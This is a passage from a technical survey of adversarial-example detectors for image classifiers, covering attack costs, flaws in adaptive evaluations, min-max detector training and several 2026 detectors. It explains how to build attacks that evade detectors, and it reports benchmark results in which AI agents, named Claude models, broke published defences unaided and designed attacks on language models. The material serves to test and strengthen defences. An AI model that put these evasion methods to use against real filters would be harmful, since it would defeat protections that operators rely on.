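Even when set to reject half of ordinary images, which few defenders could accept, the most resistant detector stopped only 38% of attacks at a distortion limit of 8/255. Against dense-layer analysis, tripling the permitted change nearly doubled the success rate, so an attacker who can allow more distortion can overcome most of the effect of a stricter threshold. The small fall in the success rate against honeypots is due to an imperfect search, not a stronger detector.

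### Computing time per image

Kantaros and colleagues timed several attacks that ignored their detector, VisionGuard, and also timed the detector's check. All figures are average seconds per image.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step gradient attack | 0.00005 | 0.0017 | 0.17 |
| PGD | 0.005 | 1.11 | 8.46 |
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 0.005 | 1.01 | 16.39 |
| VisionGuard's check | 0.0016 | 0.019 | 0.08 |

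The Carlini-Wagner attack took three times as long as the check on MNIST and about 200 times as long on ImageNet. The attack times rise so steeply partly because the images are larger and partly because the classifiers are larger. The MNIST classifier had two hidden layers of 64 units, while the ImageNet classifier was a 50-layer network.

These times also depend on how long the attacker searches. Carlini and Wagner's original settings allowed 200,000 gradient steps per image. To fit that many into 16.39 seconds, each step would have to take 0.08 milliseconds, a thousandth of the time VisionGuard needs for one check, so Kantaros and colleagues almost certainly ran a much shorter search.

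They argue that evading a detector takes longer still, because the attacker first has to fool the classifier and then run a second search that includes the detector. If both searches have the same number of steps, the second takes roughly twice as long, because each step runs the classifier on both the image and its compressed version. The whole attack would then take about three times the first search's 16.39 seconds, or about 49 seconds per ImageNet image.

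The heavy distortion in Kantaros and colleagues' white-box test may come partly from the attack's design. The second search keeps the new image close to the result of the first rather than to the original, so the two changes can add up. Carlini and Wagner's two-phase attack on the density detector instead measures distance from the original in both phases.

### The cost of averaging over randomness

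A randomised detector adds to the time if the attacker averages gradients over many random draws. No one has published a timing for VisionGuard with random transformations, but a simple estimate gives the scale. If the attacker averages 30 draws at every step, and the cost grows in proportion, an ImageNet image takes

16.39 seconds × 30 = 492 seconds, or about 8 minutes

The same calculation gives 30 seconds for CIFAR-10. The actual time could be shorter, because graphics processors can handle several draws in parallel and attacks that use one draw per step defeat some randomised defences. It could also be longer if the noisier gradient requires more steps.

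*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* measured how randomness affects the number of iterations an attack needs. The attacks were on classifiers, not detectors, and used 100 ImageNet images with random target classes. They raised the average probability of the target class to 80% in fewer than 20 iterations when the defense had no randomness, but usually needed more iterations to reach even 60% when it did.

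| Random step before classification | Iterations to reach 60% |
|---|---|
| Random cropping and rescaling | 20 to 50, depending on the crop size |
| Noise of up to 0.1 per pixel value | 35 |
| Noise of up to 0.2 per pixel value | 100 |
| Noise of up to 0.1, then fewer brightness levels | 45 |
| Noise of up to 0.2, then fewer brightness levels | 140 |

The attacks also needed larger distortions. On a normalised L2 scale, a distortion below 0.02 was enough to make the fixed classifiers confident in the wrong label. With noise, the distortion needed was more than 0.025 at the lower noise level and more than 0.035 at the higher one.

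The noise that causes this extra work also lowers the defender's accuracy on ordinary images. In a separate test on 200 ImageNet images, noise of up to 0.1 reduced accuracy from 69.4% to 63.0% with 32 brightness levels per colour, and from 68.0% to 61.0% with 16. The higher noise level that led to the 140 iterations reduces accuracy further.

Long running times can be a greater problem for testers than for attackers. A tester may need 1,000 images to measure a success rate reliably, and at 8 minutes per image that would take almost six days on one machine, whereas an attacker may need only one image. Bryniarski and colleagues report that their attacks took a few minutes on CIFAR-10 and a few hours on ImageNet on a single graphics processor. But their version of the steganalysis detector could process only one image per second, so they ran just one of their two attacks on it. At that speed,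 a search with 1,000 steps takes at least 17 minutes per image. A defender could use a slow detector to delay attackers, but it would also delay the processing of every ordinary image.

### When a delay protects

Kantaros and colleagues argue that attacks this slow are hard to use against real-time systems such as self-driving cars. Their argument is most convincing when the attacker has to alter live input. If a car's camera delivers 30 images per second, an attacker with access to the feed has 0.033 seconds to alter each one. About 490 images would pass during a single Carlini-Wagner attack. Even the single-step attack, at 0.17 seconds, would be too slow on the hardware that Kantaros and colleagues used.

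The protection may not last. Faster hardware shortens the search, and consecutive video frames look alike, so an attacker might start from the changes that worked on the previous frame.

A delay gives almost no protection when the attacker can prepare the input in advance. Someone trying to get a prohibited picture past an upload filter can spend 8 minutes or a whole night on it. An attacker making a physical object to fool a classifier can also compute the design long before a camera records it. If the detector is fixed, the attacker can reuse a successful image and so needs to run the search only once.

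*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* reaches a similarly limited conclusion. It suggests that randomness may be good enough where attackers have little time or can make only small changes.

### The work of designing an attack

An attacker needs computing time for every image but has to design the attack only once for each defence. Carlini and Wagner describe finding a suitable loss as the hardest step, and their first attempt against dropout failed. They also had to rebuild seven of the ten defences because the developers had not released their code, even when asked.

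In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need careful tuning to the defence.

Breaking a defence is still modest work for specialists by the standards of computer security. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers usually consider breaking one defence too little for a paper, so they publish attacks on eight to thirteen at a time.

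### How far AI agents can do it

*AutoAdvExBench* tests whether AI agents can break published defences without human help. It contains 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 simplified versions written as teaching exercises. The defences include detectors, specially trained classifiers and methods that clean the image first. The agent has to alter 1,000 images within a fixed distortion limit, and it breaks a defence if it reduces accuracy to less than half the original figure.

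The first results from *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) appeared in March 2025. The final version, published that July, added a newer model and a combination of several agents.

| Agent | Research defences broken | Exercises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best combination of agents | 37% | 87% |

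In the March tests, attempts cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. A full run through all 75 defences took 24 to 56 hours on a machine with one graphics processor, or roughly 20 to 45 minutes per defence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $0.51 per attempt and had a 13% success rate, so each research defence it broke cost about $4.

Many of the failures had little to do with robustness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences running in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22 and broke 11, so half of its 40 failures came before it had a working copy to attack. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library. Carlini and colleagues also had trouble with old code. They could reproduce the defences from only 46 of 211 suitable papers, after spending up to a few hours on each of the others.

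These results weaken the 2020 claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They do not show how often the agents devised new attacks, though this matters little to a defender. Other researchers had already published attacks on some of the defences, and simple gradient-free searches can break many others. Copying known attacks is probably not the main reason the agents succeeded, because giving them the earlier attack paper did not significantly improve their results.

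AI models have become much better at programming since mid-2025, so the success rates in the table probably understate what agents can do now. Agents have also begun to design attacks themselves, and their attacks on language models in *Claudini* (2026) outperformed earlier published methods.

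## Telling a robust detector from a failed attack

An adaptive attack that gets past a detector shows that the detector can be evaded, but a failed attack may mean either that no suitable images exist within the distortion limit or that the search missed them. Tramèr and colleagues report that nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test by 2020, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Yet they broke the thirteen defences mentioned earlier using only well-known techniques, so the developers' own attacks had been too weak.

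Testers can find weaknesses in an attack by running it on easier versions of the problem, where they know what should happen. If the attack fails on an easy version, its failure on the hard one is little evidence that the detector is robust.

### Removing the distortion limit

An attack is easiest when there is no limit on distortion. An attacker who may change a picture of a cat in any way can replace it with an ordinary photograph of a dog. The classifier will usually label that photograph "dog", and a detector with a 5% false positive rate accepts about 95% of such photographs. The attacker only has to pick one that passes, so the best possible success rate is 100%. If a gradient search succeeds much less often, it is missing solutions that exist. Common causes are a zero or misleading gradient, a loss that doesn't match the attacker's goal, and a mistake in the code.

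Published results sometimes show accuracy staying above zero even when the attacker is allowed very large changes, which is a warning sign that the attack was too weak. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined was a classifier built from generative models. Its developers reported attacks with L-infinity limits as large as 0.5 on MNIST and 25/255 on CIFAR-10, and even these did not reduce its accuracy to zero. With a limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn every MNIST image into the same plain grey square, so the classifier can label only about one digit in ten correctly. Tramèr and colleagues took the remaining accuracy as a sign that the attacks were inadequate.

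The tester should then raise the limit from zero in small steps and plot the success rate. A curve that falls, or levels off well below 100%, shows that the search is poor, even if each point looks plausible.

### Freezing the randomness

When testing a randomised detector, the tester should first fix its random values and give them to the attack. If the attack still fails, something other than randomness stopped it, and the tester has to repair the basic attack before trying anything else.

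If the attack succeeds, the tester can have the detector pick at random between two sets of random values, then four, then eight, while the attack averages its gradient over all of them. Success should decline gradually, since one image has to pass under more and more sets. If it collapses as soon as the second set is added, that suggests the search fails when the gradient changes, although it could also mean that no image passes under both sets. Attacking the same image with each set separately, and then with both together, helps to distinguish these two explanations.

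The tester also needs a baseline with no attack. The generative classifier mislabelled 5% to 10% of unaltered test images because it estimated its scores from a few random samples. When Tramèr and colleagues tried thousands of random changes per image, accuracy on MNIST fell below 50% because each try gave the classifier another chance to make a random error, not because of the changes themselves. An attacker could have submitted the same unaltered image until the classifier made a mistake. For a detector, the equivalent baseline is how often its verdict on the same image changes between random draws.

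### Adding steps, restarts and draws

A longer search can always keep the best image it has found so far, so the attack's success rate should rise with the number of steps and then level off. If the success rate is still rising at the longest search tested, the reported figure understates what an attacker could achieve. If it falls, something is wrong with the search or its loss. Restarting from several random points also strengthens the attack, often lowering a defence's accuracy by ten percentage points or more.

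Giving a failing attack more steps may not fix it. K-Winners-Take-All, another of the thirteen defences, keeps only the largest activations in each layer of a classifier and sets the rest to zero. Changing the input by less than 0.1% can change which activations are kept, so the loss fluctuates sharply. Its developers had tested it with attacks of 20 to 40 steps. With 400 steps, the loss still fluctuated, and PGD seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance.

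Tramèr and colleagues then estimated the average slope around the image from 20,000 random perturbations at each step. In 100 steps, this reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the claimed 13.1% to 0%. The accuracy of an adversarially trained version fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. The defence was not random, so averaging over nearby images is worth considering whenever the loss is jagged, even if the detector is fixed.

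A gradient-based white-box attack should do at least as well as a gradient-free attack that only queries the system, because the white-box attacker can send queries too. If it does worse, the gradient is probably misleading. Adversarial images transferred from another model give a weaker comparison. The best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so their failure can't confirm that a defence stops around half of all attacks.

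### Checking that the loss measures success

An attack can minimise its loss perfectly and still fail if a low loss does not mean success. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent. They list this among the lessons from five of the thirteen defences, including Yin and colleagues' system, which uses one detector per class.

An invented system of that kind shows two ways a loss can go wrong. Each class has a detector whose score is high for ordinary images of that class. The system outputs the class with the highest score, but rejects the image if that score is below zero. The attacker wants an image of a cat to receive any wrong label and be accepted, and considers three losses:

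A = −(dog + ship)

B = cat − max(dog, ship)

C = max(cat, 0) − max(dog, ship)

| Image | Cat score | Dog score | Ship score | Result | Loss A | Loss B | Loss C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | −3 | −5 | Labelled cat | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Both wrong classes raised | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | Labelled cat | −2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cat score lowered | −4 | −1 | −5 | Rejected | 6 | −3 | 1 |
| Dog score raised | 0.5 | 1.5 | −4 | Labelled dog and accepted | 2.5 | −1 | −1 |

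Only the last image is a successful attack. Loss A ranks the second image best because it rewards raising the score of every wrong class. Part of the permitted distortion therefore goes into making the cat look like a ship, when making it look like a dog would have been enough. Loss B ranks the third image best because it falls whenever the cat score drops, even if no other class scores high enough for the system to accept the image.

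Loss C is negative exactly when the attack succeeds. It treats "reject" as an extra class whose score is always zero, so the wrong class has to score higher than both the cat class and the threshold.

A real attack on Roth and colleagues' noise test had the same problem. The test flags images that the classifier labels with abnormally high confidence, so a better PGD search would only have made the adversarial images easier to detect.

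To check a loss, the tester can record its value and the system's decision for many images during the search. Every success should have a lower loss than every failure. The tester can also compute the loss on ordinary images of the target class that the system accepts, which are known successes when there is no distortion limit. If their loss is higher than that of failed attacks, running the search for longer will not fix the problem with the loss.

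### What to report

The most useful single figure is the joint success rate at a stated false positive rate, which is the share of attacked images that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. It can't always be worked out from separate success rates against the classifier and the detector. If half the images fool the classifier and half fool the detector, the joint success rate could be anything from 0% to 50%.

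The choice of images in the denominator also matters. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far report the share of successful adversarial examples that their detector accepts. This excludes attacks that failed to fool the classifier. They also report that between 96.4% and about 100% of attacks did fool it. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all attacks that fooled both the classifier and the detector, which is between 55% and 57% when the pass rate is 57%.

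Detection rates at 1% and 5% false positives show how the detector would perform at thresholds people might use, which the AUC alone cannot show. Under the same attack, the verifier from *Learning to Verify* has an AUC of 79.1% on CIFAR-10 and 79.9% on STL-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. But at a 1% false positive rate, it catches 21.5% of adversarial images on CIFAR-10 and 29.0% on STL-10. The full ROC curve lets readers check any other threshold.

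A report should also give the distortion limit, the number and size of steps, the number of restarts, the number of random draws per step, the loss and its weights, and the attacks that failed. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that many developers reuse old attacks badly because papers usually describe only the final successful version. They also suggest treating a report that gives little beyond detection rates as a warning sign, since other statistics help others find mistakes.

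### Training a detector against its attacker

The main alternative to randomising a detector is to train it on attacks designed to evade it. The result can still be a fixed detector, so nothing depends on keeping random values secret. In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid and colleagues leave the classifier F unchanged and train only the detector D:

minimise over D the average of ℓ(D(x), ordinary) + ℓ(D(x*), adversarial)

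Here ℓ is the detector's classification loss, and x* is the image produced by an attack on both F and the current D. This is min-max training, because the attacker maximises the loss over images while the defender minimises it over detectors. For each batch of ordinary images, the training program runs the attack, orthogonal gradient descent, adds the altered images to the batch, updates the detector, and then attacks the updated version. Running an attack for every batch takes a lot of computation, so the training used only 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

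The table gives averages over six detectors under orthogonal attacks with an L-infinity limit of 16/255. Attack success is measured at a 5% false positive rate. SVHN is a dataset of house number photographs.

| Dataset | AUC before | AUC after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13% | 98% | 84% | 1% |
| SVHN | 0% | 99% | 98% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 0% | 99% | 98% | 0% |

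These results fail the distortion check, despite the high accuracy. In a comparison with other detectors, robust accuracy rose from 99.2% at a distortion limit of 0.01 to 99.8% at 8/255, a limit about three times as large.

The loss curves are ambiguous too. Before the training, the attacker's loss fell to zero within a few steps. Afterwards, it soon levelled off at values orders of magnitude higher. Lapid and colleagues interpret this as a sign of robustness, but a stuck search produces the same curve. The attack's step size was 0.03, almost half the limit of 0.063, which may be too coarse when an image has to satisfy two conditions at once. Obvious next tests would be smaller steps, restarts and a different loss.

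Tramèr's reduction from detectors to classifiers gives another reason for doubt. On CIFAR-10, the detectors reject 5% of ordinary images, about 1% of attacks succeed, and the classifiers mislabel about 7% of unaltered images. If these figures held in the worst case, they would imply that an ordinary classifier exists with at least 87% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best model in Bunzel's comparison has 75.28% at the same perturbation size.

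Training a detector against a weak attack may make that attack's search fail without removing the adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues found this problem in several defences that combined another method with adversarial training. Some were less robust than adversarial training alone.

### The signature-guided verifier

*Learning to Verify*, from November 2026, applies min-max training to the verifier V, the second classifier that has to support the label chosen by the original classifier F. V starts as a copy of F and learns to recover the true label of images that fool F. For an image of class y and a target class r, the training attack looks for an image u within 8/255 that minimises

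CE(F(u), r) − CE(V(u), y) + 0.05 · G(u, r)

CE is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when a network gives the stated class a high probability. The first term pushes F to output r, and the second pushes V away from the true label y. G measures how much F's internal activations differ from a "signature", the typical pattern for ordinary images of class r. The attack takes seven steps for each training image. V then learns to label both the original and the altered image as y, while keeping its outputs on ordinary images close to F's.

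The second term can be low even when the system rejects the image. Suppose F labels a cat "dog" and V assigns nearly all its probability to "ship". The loss is low because V gives "cat" almost no probability, but the system rejects the image because V gives "dog" almost none either. An attack that instead raised V's probability for "dog" would target the actual rejection rule. If the test attacks used the same term as the training attack, they may have understated how many images can pass.

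The final tests used longer searches. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. The third attack starts from AutoAttack's images and refines them with PGD against the detector. The table shows the share of successful adversarial images that passed the detector.

| Attack | Limit | Steps | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | L-infinity 8/255 | 80 | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
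| APGD | L-infinity 8/255 | 80 | 57.5% | 56.8% | 51.2% |
| AutoAttack, then PGD | L-infinity 8/255 | 80 of PGD | 57.1% | 56.0% | 51.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner style | L2 3.0 | 160 | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

The close agreement between the L-infinity attacks is some evidence that the search has converged, but it cannot rule out a flaw that all three share, such as a poor loss or a poor balance between the two goals. Every attack also targeted one chosen label. An attacker who would accept any wrong label could try all nine on each CIFAR-10 image and keep whichever passed.

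The larger L2 limit could explain part of the rise from 57% to 96%, and the rest could come from a type of change that V had not seen in training. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distortion of 1.74, so an L2 limit of 3.0 includes every image that the L-infinity limit allows, and many more. STL-10 images normally have nine times as many pixels, so the same L2 limit allows a much smaller change to each pixel, which may be why fewer images passed there.

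The protection came from the adaptive training. Without it, the AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.7% to 1.0% in a single-run comparison. Removing only the signatures improved robustness, reducing the share of images that passed under PGD from 57.2% to 51.1%. Vashagh and Razavi-Far found that the signatures mainly helped V label ordinary images correctly.

The verifier was not tested with orthogonal gradient descent, so it is hard to compare with the detectors of Lapid and colleagues. At 8/255, those detectors appear to stop nearly every attack and the verifier fewer than half, although both methods rely on min-max training. The verifier's result is easier to believe because it does not imply a classifier with record robustness. Running each paper's attacks on the other's detector would show how much of the difference comes from the attacks.

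Both did much better than the logit detector that Hosseini and colleagues retrained 25 times, which caught only 2.9% of images from a new attack. One likely reason is that their detectors were full image networks trained on new attacks in every batch, while the earlier detector took only logits as input and was trained on a new attack once per round.

### How three other 2026 detectors compare

Three other detectors published in 2026 came with adaptive tests but without training against adaptive attacks. The table adds the verifier for comparison.

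| Detector | Longest adaptive search | Test with no distortion limit | Effect of a longer search | Adaptive detection at a fixed false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature-guided verifier | 80 steps (L-infinity), 160 (L2) | Not reported | Not reported, but three 80-step attacks agree | At 1% and 5% |
| GraphRectify | 100 steps | Not reported | The longest search did worst | Not reported |
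| Response profiles | Not stated | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| USAD | 5 steps (L-infinity), 200 (L2) | Only an L2 attack with a distance penalty | The 200-step attack did much better | At 5%, for batches |

### GraphRectify

A detector that uses a classifier's inner layers usually stops working when someone replaces the classifier. *GraphRectify*, from October 2026, tries to reuse the old detector with the new classifier. It turns four of the classifier's layers into four short lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. A small network then classifies the pattern of similarities as adversarial or not. When the classifier changes, this network stays fixed, and only the parts that translate the new classifier's layers for it need training.

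The adaptive attacks maximise the classifier's loss minus the detector's loss for the answer "ordinary", with the two losses weighted equally and the perturbation limited to an L-infinity norm of 8/255. The table gives the average AUC over three datasets and three changes of classifier for GraphRectify and for a similar detector trained from scratch on the new classifier.

| Attack | Steps | GraphRectify | Trained from scratch |
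|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step gradient attack | 1 | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| PGD | 20 | 87.4% | 81.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner loss | 40 | 88.5% | 83.5% |
| APGD style | 100 | 91.2% | 87.7% |

The longest search, a 100-step attack, was the least effective against both detectors. The attacks differ in more than their length, so this is not a clean test of adding steps. But they all search the same region, and a 100-step attack should not do worse than a single-step one. This result points to a problem with the attack.

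The equal weights are a likely cause. The classifier's loss has no upper limit, so the attack can waste perturbation on increasing it, as described earlier. Raising the detector's weight or switching to selective gradient descent would test this explanation.

Results for similar detectors also suggest that the attack was weak. GraphRectify was trained on attacks that didn't target it, yet its overall AUC under adaptive attack was 87.7%. The detectors of Lapid and colleagues averaged 13% on CIFAR-10 at the same stage, before min-max training. A simple detector that reads the classifier's activations fell to 3% when Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked it with 80 steps of PGD. GraphRectify may be more robust than these detectors, but its tests don't establish that. The GraphRectify paper also gives no results for attacks on the classifier alone, which would show whether adding the detector to the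 attack's objective had any effect.

### Response profiles of vision-language models

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses models such as CLIP, which score how well an image matches a piece of text. Its October detector compares each image with 70 general prompts in seven categories, such as animals, vehicles and food. It summarises the scores in 43 numbers, some of which measure how much the scores change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. A small network uses these numbers to classify the image as ordinary or adversarial.

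The table gives AUCs on CIFAR-10. The last column is for a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of ordinary images, allowing for how much the features normally vary. The flow attack warps the image slightly instead of changing pixel values directly.

| Attack | Response profiles, attack ignores detector | Response profiles, adaptive attack | Mahalanobis distance, adaptive attack |
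|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 98.9% | 82.4% | 74.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.6% | 78.6% | 69.9% |
| Flow | 99.9% | 76.9% | 64.0% |

The adaptive attacks clearly had some effect, but the two tests of response profiles used different protocols, so the difference between their results does not measure that effect exactly. The attacks that ignored the detector used a limit of 0.04 and 20 steps for PGD. The paper does not state the objective, limit or number of steps for the adaptive attacks, so readers cannot judge how strong those attacks were.

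The Mahalanobis result suggests that the attack could have been much stronger. When the same two researchers attacked a simpler Mahalanobis detector in *Learning to Verify*, the detector's AUC on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.55%. That detector was used with an ordinary image classifier instead of a vision-language model, which could explain part of the difference. A tester could check whether the attack was too weak by running the 80-step attack from *Learning to Verify* on both detectors in the table.

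### USAD and batches of images

*USAD*, from June 2026, compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of ordinary ones, using two statistics. One measures whether the classifier's internal features are unusually spread out or bunched together. The other measures how each image's features vary across 200 copies with random noise. To set the threshold, the detector repeatedly shuffles the two sets together and records how large a difference arises by chance. This limits false alarms to about 5% of ordinary batches, as long as ordinary images still resemble the reference set.

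The main adaptive attack uses PGD on the unweighted objective described earlier, with a limit of 4/255. These are the shares of fully adversarial CIFAR-10 batches that the detector caught.

| Detector and attack | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAD, ordinary PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| USAD, adaptive PGD | 81.8% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Spread statistic alone, adaptive PGD | 18.6% | 32.6% | 61.4% |

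The attack took only five steps, which is few for any attack and especially for one that has to deal with noise. Each step was a fifth of the distortion limit, so a pixel could reach the limit only by moving in the same direction every time. This left the attack almost no opportunity to correct a mistake.

A longer attack in the appendix, a 200-step Carlini-Wagner attack that included the detector in its objective, reduced detection of 50-image batches from 100% to 44.8%. It also completely evaded PFD, a recent detector that judges images one at a time. The earlier 100% was therefore not a worst case, though the extra steps may not explain the whole drop, because the longer attack also used a different loss and much smaller changes.

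Even 44.8% may overstate the robustness. The attack penalised distortion but did not limit it, and an attacker with no limit could replace the whole batch with ordinary images of other classes, which would raise an alarm only about 5% of the time. The attack used fixed weights and its mean L2 distortion was only 0.072, so searching for weights that allowed larger changes might have evaded the detector more often.

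Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a distortion this small changes each value by about a third of one step on the 0-to-255 scale, and saving the image with whole-number values would erase it. Testers should therefore round the final images before counting successes.

An attacker can also evade a batch detector by hiding one altered image among ordinary ones. Against PGD attacks that ignored the detector and had a perturbation limit of 8/255, *USAD* caught 65% of 50-image batches when five images were adversarial. When only one image was adversarial, it flagged 5% of batches, the same as its false alarm rate. When 10% of the images were adversarial, increasing the batch size to 1,000 raised detection to 96%. When 2% were, detection was still only 11%.
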